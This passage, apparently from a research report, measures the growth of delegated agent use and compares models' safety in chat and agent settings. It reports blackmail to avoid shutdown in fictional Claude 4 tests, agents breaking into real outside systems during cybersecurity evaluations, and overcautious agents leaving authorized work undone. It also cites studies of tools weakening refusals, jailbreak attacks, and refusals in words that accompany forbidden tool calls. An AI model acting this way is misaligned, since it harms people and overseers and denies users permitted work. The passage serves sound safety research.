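Odds also grow at a constant rate when both kinds of use do. If delegated use grows by 50% a month and conversation by 5%, the odds of delegated use grow by about 43% every month. Its share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. Reporting growth as a multiple of the share doesn't solve this problem, because a share of 26.8% can't quintuple again without passing 100%.

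For the average outside engineer, a fivefold rise to 26.8% implies a share of about 5.4% in January. The odds were then

January: 0.054 / 0.946 ≈ 0.057

June: 0.268 / 0.732 ≈ 0.366

The odds for the average engineer, as opposed to all engineers' tokens pooled, rose about 6.4 times in a little over five months. That is 2.7 doublings, or one roughly every two months. Johnston and colleagues say only that the share "quintupled", but the doubling time stays between 1.9 and 2.1 months if the true multiple was anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5.

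The January and June figures are not enough to establish a trend, though. If the odds kept doubling every two months, the average engineer's Codex share would reach about 75% by mid-December 2026. But if half of these engineers' AI use will always suit ChatGPT better, the share would level off at 50%. A curve with that ceiling fits both figures equally well but reaches only 47% by mid-December.

The pace can also change abruptly. The share of tokens that OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff used on Codex rose from 20% to 75% in one month, a twelvefold increase in the odds that a given token was used there. A forecast based on the previous three months would have been far too low, and one based on that month's growth would soon have been too high.

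The time people have to supervise agents could plausibly limit how far delegated work grows. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck on what agents produce at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee there also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes heavy users who feel worn out by supervising several agents at once. But this would mainly limit supervised work. Scheduled jobs that nobody watches can keep adding to the delegated share of tokens even when people have no time left to supervise.

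Odds can still mislead when the starting share is tiny. The Next Web reports that Codex use by non-developers grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organizations from August 2025. A 137-fold rise could take a group from 0.005% to 0.7% of people, which would be a very fast change in the odds but would still leave more than 99% of people outside the group.

### The main series side by side

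The last column of the table gives the direction of each series and how long its odds took to double, assuming a constant rate between the first and last values.

| Source | Population | Unit | First value | Last value | Direction and doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude.ai users | Automated share of conversations | 41%, January 2025 | 44%, February 2026 | Up slightly, 6 years |
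| Anthropic | API customers | Automated share of transcripts | 77%, August 2025 | Lower, February 2026 | Down |
| Johnston and colleagues | Engineers outside OpenAI | Average person's share of output tokens | About 5.4%, January 2026 | 26.8%, June 2026 | Up, 2 months |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's workers | Average person's share of output tokens | Under 10%, August 2025 | Over 85%, June 2026 | Up, under 2 months |
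| EconoTimes | OpenRouter customers | Agentic keys' share of all tokens, including reread text | 8%, October 2025 | 76%, October 2026 | Up, 2.3 months |
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers who publish their sessions | Sessions in which the agent writes over 99% of the code | Under 20%, February 2026 | Over 50%, by September 2026 | Up, 3.5 months or less |
| Robbes and colleagues | Established GitHub projects | Projects with visible agent traces | 15%, October 2025 | 26%, April 2026 | Up, 6 months |
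| McKinsey | Firms with revenue above $1 billion | Firms scaling agents | 27%, 2025 | 40%, August 2026 | Up, 14 months |

The series that count tokens grow fastest, while those that count projects or firms grow more slowly, partly because each project or firm counts only once, however much its use of agents increases. The fast series also come mostly from software work or from companies that build agents, so a doubling time of two months doesn't describe AI users in general.

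The Claude.ai series is best read as roughly flat. Neither the three-point rise nor the autumn fall, which reduced the odds by about 15%, is larger than the effect of Anthropic's change of classifier. The six-year figure is based on that rise, so it should not be taken literally.

### How total delegation can rise while every surface declines

When people move between products, the delegated share can fall in every product while the overall share rises. In this invented example, people bring 1,000 tasks a month to a chat app and a coding agent.

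| Surface | Tasks in January | Delegated in January | Tasks in June | Delegated in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 900 | 360 (40%) | 600 | 210 (35%) |
| Coding agent | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 340 (85%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |

From January to June, the delegated share of tasks fell by five points on both the chat app and the coding agent, yet it rose by ten points overall because use shifted toward the coding agent. If each had kept its January share of all tasks, overall delegation would have fallen by five points. But in June people delegated 85% of tasks on the coding agent and 35% on the chat app, so the move of 30% of all tasks from the app to the agent added 15 points.

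Something similar may have happened to Claude in the winter of 2025–26. The automated share fell on the API and dropped one percentage point on Claude.ai, while coding kept moving from Claude.ai to the API. Whether total delegation rose depends on how much the API grew relative to Claude.ai, which Anthropic's samples don't measure. In February, Anthropic sampled a million records from each, regardless of actual volume, so pooling the two samples would give the wrong total for delegation.

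A change in the mix of customers can have the same effect. Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, writes in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that business customers bring in over 40% of the company's revenue and should match consumers by the end of 2026. In June, Codex generated 63.3% of organizations' tokens and 16.5% of individuals'. If we make the very rough assumption that each group's share of tokens equals its share of revenue, a rise in organizations' share from 40% to 50% would raise Codex's overall share from about 35% to 40%, even if neither group changed its habits.

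### Why people delegate more

The steep growth of early 2026 probably happened mainly because agents became easier to get and use, and better models made them worth using. The evidence for this is mostly timing, and several things changed at once.

Early agents suited people who were comfortable typing commands. Anthropic released Claude Code as a command-line tool in February 2025, and the first version of OpenAI's Codex was also limited to the command line. According to Axios, Anthropic released a consumer web version first, in October 2025, and both companies launched desktop apps in 2026. OpenAI's Mac app came out on 2 February, when the company also opened Codex to its free and cheapest plans. LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex Users More Than Tripled Since Beginning of 2026* (2026) reports over a million downloads in the first week and initial user growth of 60% a week.

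OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported on 2 June that weekly users had grown more than sixfold since the app's launch. Johnston and colleagues found more than fivefold growth since 1 January. Both figures are lower limits, but together they suggest that little of the growth came in January, before the app existed. The app may not explain all of the later growth, since LatestLY also credits models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, and free access would have brought in new users even without an app.

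Better models are the most obvious alternative explanation. Aubakirova and colleagues date the start of the change to December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model. Models that plan and check their work can finish longer jobs, so people have more reason to delegate those jobs. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability were the only cause, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. But Codex use is far more common in organizations than among individuals. Anthropic (2026) found a gap in autonomy between Claude Code and chat on the same class of model, which also suggests that capability isn't the only cause.

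These comparisons are between people or products using the same model at about the same time. They are good evidence of who delegates, but much weaker evidence of why the same people delegate more than they did a year ago. A better model could raise delegation everywhere and still leave large gaps between groups, because only some groups have the files, permissions and review procedures that an agent needs.

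Employers can supply those things, and they can also push staff to use agents, as OpenAI did with its own. OpenAI reports that its heaviest-using business customers run hands-on sessions and show successful uses to other teams. Each week, 21% of active users at these firms use plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. At typical firms, total token use grew only 1.9- to 2.8-fold over the past year, depending on the industry. These differences are consistent with employers influencing adoption, but the firms that organize training may be those whose staff were already keen on agents.

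The evidence that cheaper tokens are driving the shift is weaker. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculates that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. The six models that handle most of the traffic deliver about 77% of the performance of the best models at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. He also cites spending data from Ramp, a payments company, as evidence that customers respond to price. But lower prices make chat cheaper too, so they change the mix only if they increase delegated work more than chat. That is plausible because an agent's job uses so many more tokens, but Tunguz's figures don't measure this. People on a fixed monthly plan may not notice the price of a token until they reach a usage limit.

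Some of the measured rise may not reflect more delegation. If agents start writing twice as much per task and chat stays the same, the odds that an output token came from an agent double, even if no one delegates anything new. This is a real concern at OpenAI, where the median researcher's monthly output tokens rose more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth across OpenAI to both the move from chat to agents and more intensive use of the agents.

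This problem affects the average engineer's share less, because an engineer who never opens Codex counts as zero however much Codex writes for others. Nobody's share can exceed 100%, so at least 26.8% of these engineers must have used Codex in June. But the fivefold rise could have come from five times as many users, heavier use by the same people, or a mix of the two. The rise also includes any ordinary questions that engineers now ask in Codex instead of ChatGPT.

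### Data that could separate the explanations

OpenAI has the data for a good test of the app's effect. The Mac app came out weeks before the Windows version, and in that time people on both systems had access to the same models at the same prices. If Codex use grew faster among Mac users in those weeks, and had been growing at similar rates in both groups before, the app would be the likely cause. The earlier growth rates matter because Mac users may be more inclined to try new tools.

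A price cut offers a similar test. Customers who pay per token should delegate more after a cut, while those on fixed monthly plans should change little. To measure employer pressure, a large firm could train its departments in random order and compare the trained departments with those still waiting. To isolate the effect of a new model, companies could give it to a random half of users a few weeks early, in the same product and at the same price.

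The effect of changed measurement is the easiest to check, because a company can run the same classifier on old and new conversations. OpenAI could publish monthly figures for the percentage of engineers who use Codex and the typical number of output tokens per task. Readers could then tell how much of the fivefold rise came from new users and how much from longer output.

### A range for each unit

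Outside the AI companies themselves, the defensible answers for 2026 vary widely.

In the month to mid-June, under 1% of OpenAI's active individual users and about 17% of its active users in organizations used its agent. These figures don't count delegation inside ChatGPT.

In February, about 32% of Claude.ai conversations were directive and 44% were automated in the Index's broader sense. These shares had changed little over the preceding months. Many of these conversations were small requests, so the share in which an agent does a sizeable job must be much lower.

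The agent's share of output tokens on OpenAI's products ranged from about 17% for individuals to 64% for enterprise customers. OpenRouter's figures imply a share of roughly 37% in September, excluding API keys with mixed use. Growth was also fastest when measured in tokens. Among the heaviest adopters, the odds that a token came from agent use doubled every two to three months.

Neither these figures nor any public series gives the share of all AI tasks that people delegate. Each publisher covers only part of the total. OpenAI's Signals series leaves out Codex, its token shares leave out its API, and Anthropic doesn't publish the relative sizes of its surfaces. Models that companies run on their own machines may leave no record with any publisher. Even if every company released its volumes, an outsider couldn't add OpenAI's tokens to Anthropic's conversations. A total would need a shared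 definition of a task, a shared rule for when a task counts as delegated, and a count from every large provider. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep their volumes private.

The OpenAI series behind the two-month doubling time stop in June 2026, and Anthropic last updated its Index dashboard on 26 June. OpenAI's data on personal plans run to September but exclude Codex, and OpenRouter's run to October but cover only requests sent through its platform. If a company paused an agent product or tightened its usage limits in the autumn, growth could have slowed or reversed, and the June figures would not show it.

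## Whether models fail at different rates in chat and in agent use

A shift toward delegated work changes a model's overall failure rate only if the model fails more or less often as an agent than in chat. Researchers test this by giving a model the same request twice, once as a chat message and once with tools that could carry it out. Nearly all of these tests use harmful requests and check whether the model refuses. In the 2026 tests, most models refused less often when they had tools, but the difference ranged from zero to more than 80 percentage points, and in some results models refused more often with tools.

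### The same request with and without tools

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a published set of harmful tasks for agents. The researchers kept each task's text the same and changed the instructions around it. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | Chat | Agent role, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools, told to act |
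|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Refusals fell in all eight models between the first column and the last, by 15.5 to 84.4 points. Telling a model that it was an agent had no consistent effect. Showing it the tools consistently lowered refusals, even when the instructions told it to answer in prose, and accounted for 23% to 62% of the full drop.

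Chat results were also a poor guide to which model would be safest as an agent. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but when given tools, one refused about a tenth of requests and the other refused more than three quarters.

The chat and tool-use results aren't perfectly comparable because compliance was measured differently. In chat, a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, while with tools, compliance meant calling one of the functions that AgentHarm links to the harmful task. Rodríguez and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, and a model that reasons before it acts may behave differently. But they averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction, so one odd phrasing can't explain the gap.

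Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, also tested Llama-3.1-8B, using a different set of 400 harmful requests. The model refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. Both studies found a steep fall in refusals, but the failure rate rose by very different factors. In the AgentHarm test, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from about 6% to 90%, a factor of 15. In Pan and colleagues' test it rose from 42% to 97%, a factor of 2.3. The second factor is smaller because the model was already failing so often in that chat test, so neither factor can be used to correct an older chat record.

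### Why tools weaken refusals

Pan and colleagues examined which part of an agent's setup makes it harder to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's internal activity. Certain patterns of activity are typically stronger for harmful requests, so researchers can use them to score each request. The quality of the scores is measured by the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, this probability was 0.927 in chat. It stayed about the same with an agent role and fell slightly, to 0.891, with instructions on how to use tools. Adding the tool descriptions lowered it to 0.740.

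The format of the tool descriptions mattered more than their content. Developers usually describe tools to a model in a structured, code-like format. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the same descriptions as ordinary text, the score recovered to 0.885. When they kept the structured format but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, the score reached only 0.776. They suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate this format with taking action.

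If they are right, developers can fix much of the gap. Pan and colleagues added a check that judges each request against plain-text descriptions of the tools before the agent acts. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that their models still registered harm when they had tools, but needed a stronger signal before they refused. The difference was largest in the third of requests that the models registered as least harmful, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. A model's refusals of flagrant requests in chat may therefore predict its behavior as an agent better than its refusals of borderline ones.

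Refusals were also easier to break when a model had tools. The researchers ran an automated attack, which changes the input step by step, on requests that each model had refused both in chat and with tools. Within 40 steps, the attack broke every refusal by Llama-3.1-70B when the model had tools and none in chat.

### Counting failures in both directions

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Their headline measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden tool call in the matching version with tools. It ranged from 10% to 52% across the models.

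This measure counts changes in only one direction, so it leaves out requests that a model accepted in chat but didn't act on when it had tools. The study also reports the overall rates, which allow a fuller comparison.

| Model | Not refused in chat | Forbidden call with tools | Forbidden call among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
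| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

On these totals, three of the five models failed less often with tools. Llama-3.1-70B failed at similar rates with and without tools, and only Qwen3-14B failed much more often with them.

The first two columns measure slightly different things. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes unsafe advice, blocked attempts to call a tool, and real changes to an outside system. Gupta and colleagues' chat figures measure advice, while their tool figures measure attempts, because they generated the calls without running them. They counted a call only if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, so a model that gave harmful advice without calling a tool would count as safe in the second column.

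Some models also seem safe because they do little. Command R 7B called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It called a tool on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. A company that wants work done would probably choose a model that acts more often, or push this one to do so. The tool versions of the prompts named particular tools, so Gupta and colleagues can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording.

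### Refusals that don't stop the action

A model can also refuse in words and still make a tool call it shouldn't. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six commercial and open-weight models as agents in simulated workplaces and looked for runs that contained both a refusal and a forbidden tool call. When standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 (79.3%) of the 266 runs whose final message was a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7.2% of such runs. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of harmful tool calls by smaller open-weight models came in the same turn as a refusal.

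These studies have no separate chat version, so they don't show how often the same models would have failed in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira also scored the first message after all the tool calls finished. In some runs, the model may have looked up the data and then declined to pass it on, which is better than handing it over.

Still, a reviewer who reads only the final message in an agent's log would record some of these runs as successes.

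An older result that Cartagena and Teixeira summarize is now mainly of historical interest. Kumar and colleagues built a browser agent on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and it attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviors even though the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts behind that figure to get past the model's refusals, so it didn't reflect ordinary use even then.

### Newer models and the software around them

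Most of the paired tests use open-weight models, many of them fairly small. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four of OpenAI's models. The researchers sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model by itself and then through five *harnesses* for scientific work. A harness is the instructions and software that turn a model into an agent. A model failed on a request if it gave at least one harmful answer in three tries. The table shows how many percentage points each harness added to the failure rate for undisguised requests.

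| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With 50 requests, each request counts for two percentage points, so the small entries could easily be noise. The large ones are not, and they shrink from left to right. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests by itself and 72% inside DrugAgent, while none of the harnesses made GPT-6-Luna worse. STELLA didn't raise the failure rate of any of the four models. At least for plain requests, the gap between chat and agents varies with the model and the harness, and a finding about GPT-5.2 could be out of date for its successors.

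The newer models did less well against a persistent attacker. Lee and colleagues also used a program that rewords a request in response to each answer. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% when the model was inside a harness. Against GPT-5.5, the program's success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. The researchers ran this test only once because of its cost. The results suggest that models could have equally good records with well-meaning customers in chat and in agent use, yet be much easier to misuse as agents.

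Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a harness causes the change. For models that read images, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) offers a partial explanation. On three benchmarks, models, including proprietary ones, refused harmful requests less often when they had tools. As tool output accumulates, the harmful part of the original request becomes less prominent in the model's context. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals. The same mechanism might make long jobs riskier than short ones.

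### Harm that nobody asks for

Most people who delegate work aren't asking for anything harmful. Their agents are more likely to encounter a hazard during the task, such as a warning on a web page that makes the next click unwise.

*SEAM* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one version of each task, the user's instruction included a sentence describing the hazard, and general-purpose models took the harmful action in 1.1% to 22.0% of cases. In the other version, the pages were identical but the user didn't mention the hazard, so the agent had to notice it on the screen. The rate of harmful actions was 16.3 to 80.7 percentage points higher in this version. Two models built for operating computers took the harmful action in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases even when the user described the hazard.

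Both versions involve agents, so this isn't a comparison with chat. But the version with the warning resembles chat in one respect, because users in a conversation usually supply the relevant facts. Chat records would therefore contain few cases in which a model had to find the danger itself, so good behavior in them would be weak evidence of how the model copes when it has to.

### How far chat-based training carried over

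In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write that when the company trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat without tool use. They say this had been enough for models used mostly in chat, but wasn't enough for agents. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

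Kutasov and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that chat training *can* carry over to agent use. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The conversations involved no tools, and Claude never faced the dilemma itself. Yet the rate of misconduct fell from 22% to roughly zero across three agent tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

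Training on scenarios much closer to the tests worked less well. About 30 million tokens of examples in which the model behaved properly reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the model behaved that way, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior generalizes better than showing the behavior alone. They also found that adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat training helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

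*Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small pilot suggesting that cruder chat training doesn't carry over as well to agent use. Several open-weight models were trained on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges. One model then made fewer harmful tool calls but also fewer harmless ones. Two others stopped calling tools for harmless requests altogether. Both results are compatible if the content of the chat training matters more than its format.

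Anthropic tested its own models with its own tests, and it has an interest in showing that it has fixed the problem. The tests have no chat version, so the fall from 22% doesn't show whether Claude is now as safe with tools as without them. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might still take harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

Some developers now report agent results separately. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, includes a table on harmful compliance in simulated agent work. In one of the two tests, the developer places the model at a point in a job where the next step would be unsafe and checks whether the model takes that step. In the other, a second AI system plays out the scenario with the model over several turns.

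The developer reports low rates, but the first test has only ten scenarios for each kind of harm, with three attempts at each. A model that passed all 30 attempts could still have a true failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. If the three attempts at a scenario always had the same result, the test would in effect have only ten cases, and the upper limit would be about 26%. The agent tests also exclude offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer says these are hard to simulate realistically and are covered by other evaluations.

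### What artificial tests can exaggerate

The simulated workplaces in these studies are often more dangerous than real ones. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, the tools returned all the available data regardless of the query, and in four of the six industries any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. A real hospital or bank could restrict which data the agent can access. Most of their scenarios also used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, which few ordinary customers would write.

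False alarms explain only a small part of the results. On legitimate requests, 3.8% of runs triggered the rules for forbidden calls, although DeepSeek V3.2 triggered them in 14.2%. With neutral instructions, five of the six models made a forbidden call in 67% to 79% of the harmful scenarios.

Those rates depended heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives the model. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with neutral instructions. A short reminder to check that each action was authorized raised this to 73%, and encouragement to use tools lowered it to 16%. Two companies using the same model could therefore have very different safety records.

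Agents can also be too cautious. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, varied whether a task looked risky and, separately, whether the agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. The low completion rate suggests that the agent is safe partly because it leaves permitted work undone, and users may respond by loosening its restrictions.

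Even a perfectly realistic test of refusals wouldn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because it starts from harmful requests, and the rate in use also depends on how often people make them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chat request in 1,000 is harmful and the model goes along with 5% of those, while one agent request in 10,000 is harmful and the model goes along with half. Both kinds of use then produce five harmful results per 100,000 requests, even though the failure rate in the test is ten times higher for agent use. None of these studies measures how often people send harmful requests to each kind of product.

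### Real incidents without a denominator

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the systems of real outside organizations. These cases show that agents can cause harm outside a test environment, which paired experiments with mock tools can't show.

Without a count of the test runs in which the agent had some route to the outside, the break-ins don't establish how often such failures happen. Three would be a high rate in 1,000 such runs and a very low one in a million. The number of failures is also unclear. In OpenAI's case, many agents took part in a single attack and exchanged messages about it, so it could count as one failure or as hundreds that aren't independent of one another.

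The agents were also working on hacking tasks, so even a precise rate would be of little use for estimating how often an agent that processes invoices fails. The disclosures can't be compared with a similar list for chat either, because the two kinds of failure are discovered in different ways. An organization may well notice a break-in and investigate it, whereas bad advice in a private conversation usually leaves no outside victim who can trace the damage back to a model. Public incidents would therefore consist mostly of agent failures even if models failed just as often in chat.

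## How a changed mix alters the weight of older evidence

A million observed interactions without a serious failure give a company good evidence about a model, but only for the mix of uses those interactions covered. Reliability engineers have methods for working out how much of that evidence still counts when the mix changes.

### The mixture formula and the rule of three

Suppose use falls into several kinds, and kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all interactions and fails at a rate *qᵢ*. The overall failure rate *Q* is each kind's share times its failure rate, added up:

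*Q* = *p₁q₁* + *p₂q₂* + … + *pₘqₘ*

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies this formula to nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when its temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. In that setting, each kind of use is a plant fault that the system has to respond to. For an AI model with two kinds of use, chat and agentic work, the formula needs only the agentic share and the failure rate for each kind.

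Nobody knows those two rates exactly. Serious failures are rare, so a record may contain none, and dividing zero failures by the number of interactions gives a rate of zero, which is too good to believe. Statisticians instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If each of *n* independent interactions fails with probability *q*, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

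(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *q*) is almost exactly −*q* when *q* is small. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, we would see no events in *n* trials less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. For a hundred operations without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is 3%.

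### A clean record under a new mix

Suppose an invented record of 1,000,000 interactions contains 950,000 chat conversations and 50,000 agent sessions, with no serious failure in either. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per million for the whole record. Applied separately, it gives 3.2 per million for chat (3/950,000) and 60 per million for agents (3/50,000). The agent bound is higher only because there are fewer agent sessions.

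Now suppose that agent sessions grow from 5% to 60% of interactions. Putting the two separate bounds into the mixture formula gives

0.4 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 60 ≈ 37 per million,

about twelve times the pooled figure. The model hasn't changed and nobody has seen it fail. The company just has much less evidence about the kind of use that now dominates.

The 37 has a lower confidence level than the 3. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%, and the procedure guarantees only 90% confidence that both hold. To guarantee 95%, each bound would need 97.5% confidence, which raises the combined figure to about 46 per million.

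Bishop and Povyakalo have a better method, which is to find the worst combination of failure rates that is still plausible after a record with no failures. At 95% confidence, a combination is ruled out if it would have produced more than about three failures on average. An agent rate of 60 per million would have produced three failures in the 50,000 agent sessions, so the worst plausible case pairs that rate with a chat rate of zero. At the new mix, this comes to 36 per million. Adding the separate bounds gives a higher figure because it combines the highest plausible rate for each kind of use, and those two rates together would have produced six failures on average.

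With two or more kinds of use and *nᵢ* clean interactions of kind *i*, their bound is three times the largest value of *pᵢ*/*nᵢ*. The kind of use with the least evidence relative to its new share sets the bound, and the rest of the record has no effect on it. Another billion clean chats would leave the bound at 36 per million. To get it back to 3 per million, the company would need 550,000 more agent sessions without a failure.

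Bishop (2002) found in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* that engineers can sometimes derive a maximum failure rate that holds however people's use of a program changes. For the invented record, that maximum is 60 per million, the bound if people only delegate. It holds only if agent sessions themselves do not change in kind.

### The effective size of a reweighted record

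Survey researchers face a similar problem when a sample contains too few rural households. They give each rural household more weight, which corrects the mix but makes the result depend on fewer answers. The *effective sample size* is the number of evenly weighted answers that would give equally precise results. The survey statistician Leslie Kish estimated it as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

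In the invented record, each chat gets a weight of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and each agent session a weight of 0.60/0.05, or 12. The weights add up to 1,000,000, and the effective size is

1,000,000² / (950,000 × 0.42² + 50,000 × 12²) ≈ 136,000.

Reweighted to the new mix, the million interactions give about as much precision as 136,000 drawn directly from it. That figure fairly summarizes the precision lost in estimating an ordinary average, but it comes from Kish's formula. Kalton, Brick and Lê warn in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that the formula assumes the groups have equal averages and equal variation. Here, that means assuming that chat and agents fail equally often, and the company is still trying to find out whether they do.

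The formula is also unsafe for records with no failures. Applying the rule of three to the 136,000 gives 22 per million, which is too low for a 95% bound. If agents failed at 37 per million and chat never failed, the overall rate at the new mix would be 22 per million, but the 50,000 agent sessions in the invented record would still pass without a failure about 16% of the time. This makes 22 per million an 84% bound. Bishop and Povyakalo examine an equivalent earlier formula by Ehrenberger and show that it can be far too low. In their numerical example, it gives about 2 failures per 1,000 demands, when the true bound is 40 per 1,000.

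Bishop and Povyakalo's method reduces the record to about 83,000 "relevant" interactions, made up of all 50,000 agent sessions and about 33,000 of the chats. This is the number to use with the rule of three.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises the same formula as it is used in computer simulation. The formula uses only the weights, so a set of samples can look large while being useless for the quantity being estimated. If the record in the invented case contained a million chats and no agent sessions, every chat would get the same weight and the formula would return an effective size of one million, even though the record would hold no direct evidence about 60% of future use.

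### The share has to match the failure rate

The bound depends heavily on the agentic share used in the formula. Among engineers at organizations outside OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues put this share at 26.8% for the average person and 88.3% for all their use pooled together. The table applies both figures to the invented record as if they were shares of interactions.

| Agentic share | Separate bounds combined, per million | Bishop and Povyakalo's bound, per million | Relevant interactions |
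|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 26.8% | 18 | 16 | 187,000 |
| 60% | 37 | 36 | 83,000 |
| 88.3% | 53 | 53 | 57,000 |

Both published figures are shares of output tokens, while the invented record counts conversations and sessions. The share has to be in the same unit as the failure rate, whether that is sessions or tokens. Mixing the two can produce a large correction where none is due. Suppose that agents account for 5% of the interactions in the record but 60% of the tokens, as in the invented week of 100 people. Someone who read that the agentic share of tokens "is now 60%" and applied it to the per-session bounds would raise the estimate twelvefold, although the mix hadn't changed.

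Measuring use in tasks instead of tokens can greatly lower the bound. If an agent's task uses 10 times as many tokens as a chat task, agents' 88.3% share of tokens becomes 43% of tasks, and the combined bound falls from 53 to about 28 per million. If it uses 100 times as many, agents' share of tasks is 7% and the bound is about 7 per million.

The 26.8% is an average across engineers who never open Codex and heavy users, so the bound of 18 per million fits hardly any individual engineer. The bound is 3.2 per million for an engineer who only chats and 60 per million for one who only delegates. An employer estimating the expected number of failures across the firm needs the pooled share, converted into tasks.

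### How quickly new evidence outweighs old

Fast growth makes old evidence matter less, because most of the exposure is recent. If use doubles every two months, and has done so for some time, total exposure to date doubles every two months as well. The total was therefore half its present size two months ago, and half of all exposure so far is less than two months old. In general, the fraction older than *t* months is

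2^(−*t*/2).

If the number of delegated sessions doubles every two months, only an eighth of all such sessions so far are more than six months old, and less than 2% are more than a year old. Weekly users of Codex grew at roughly this pace in the first half of 2026, though the number of users is only a rough guide to the number of sessions.

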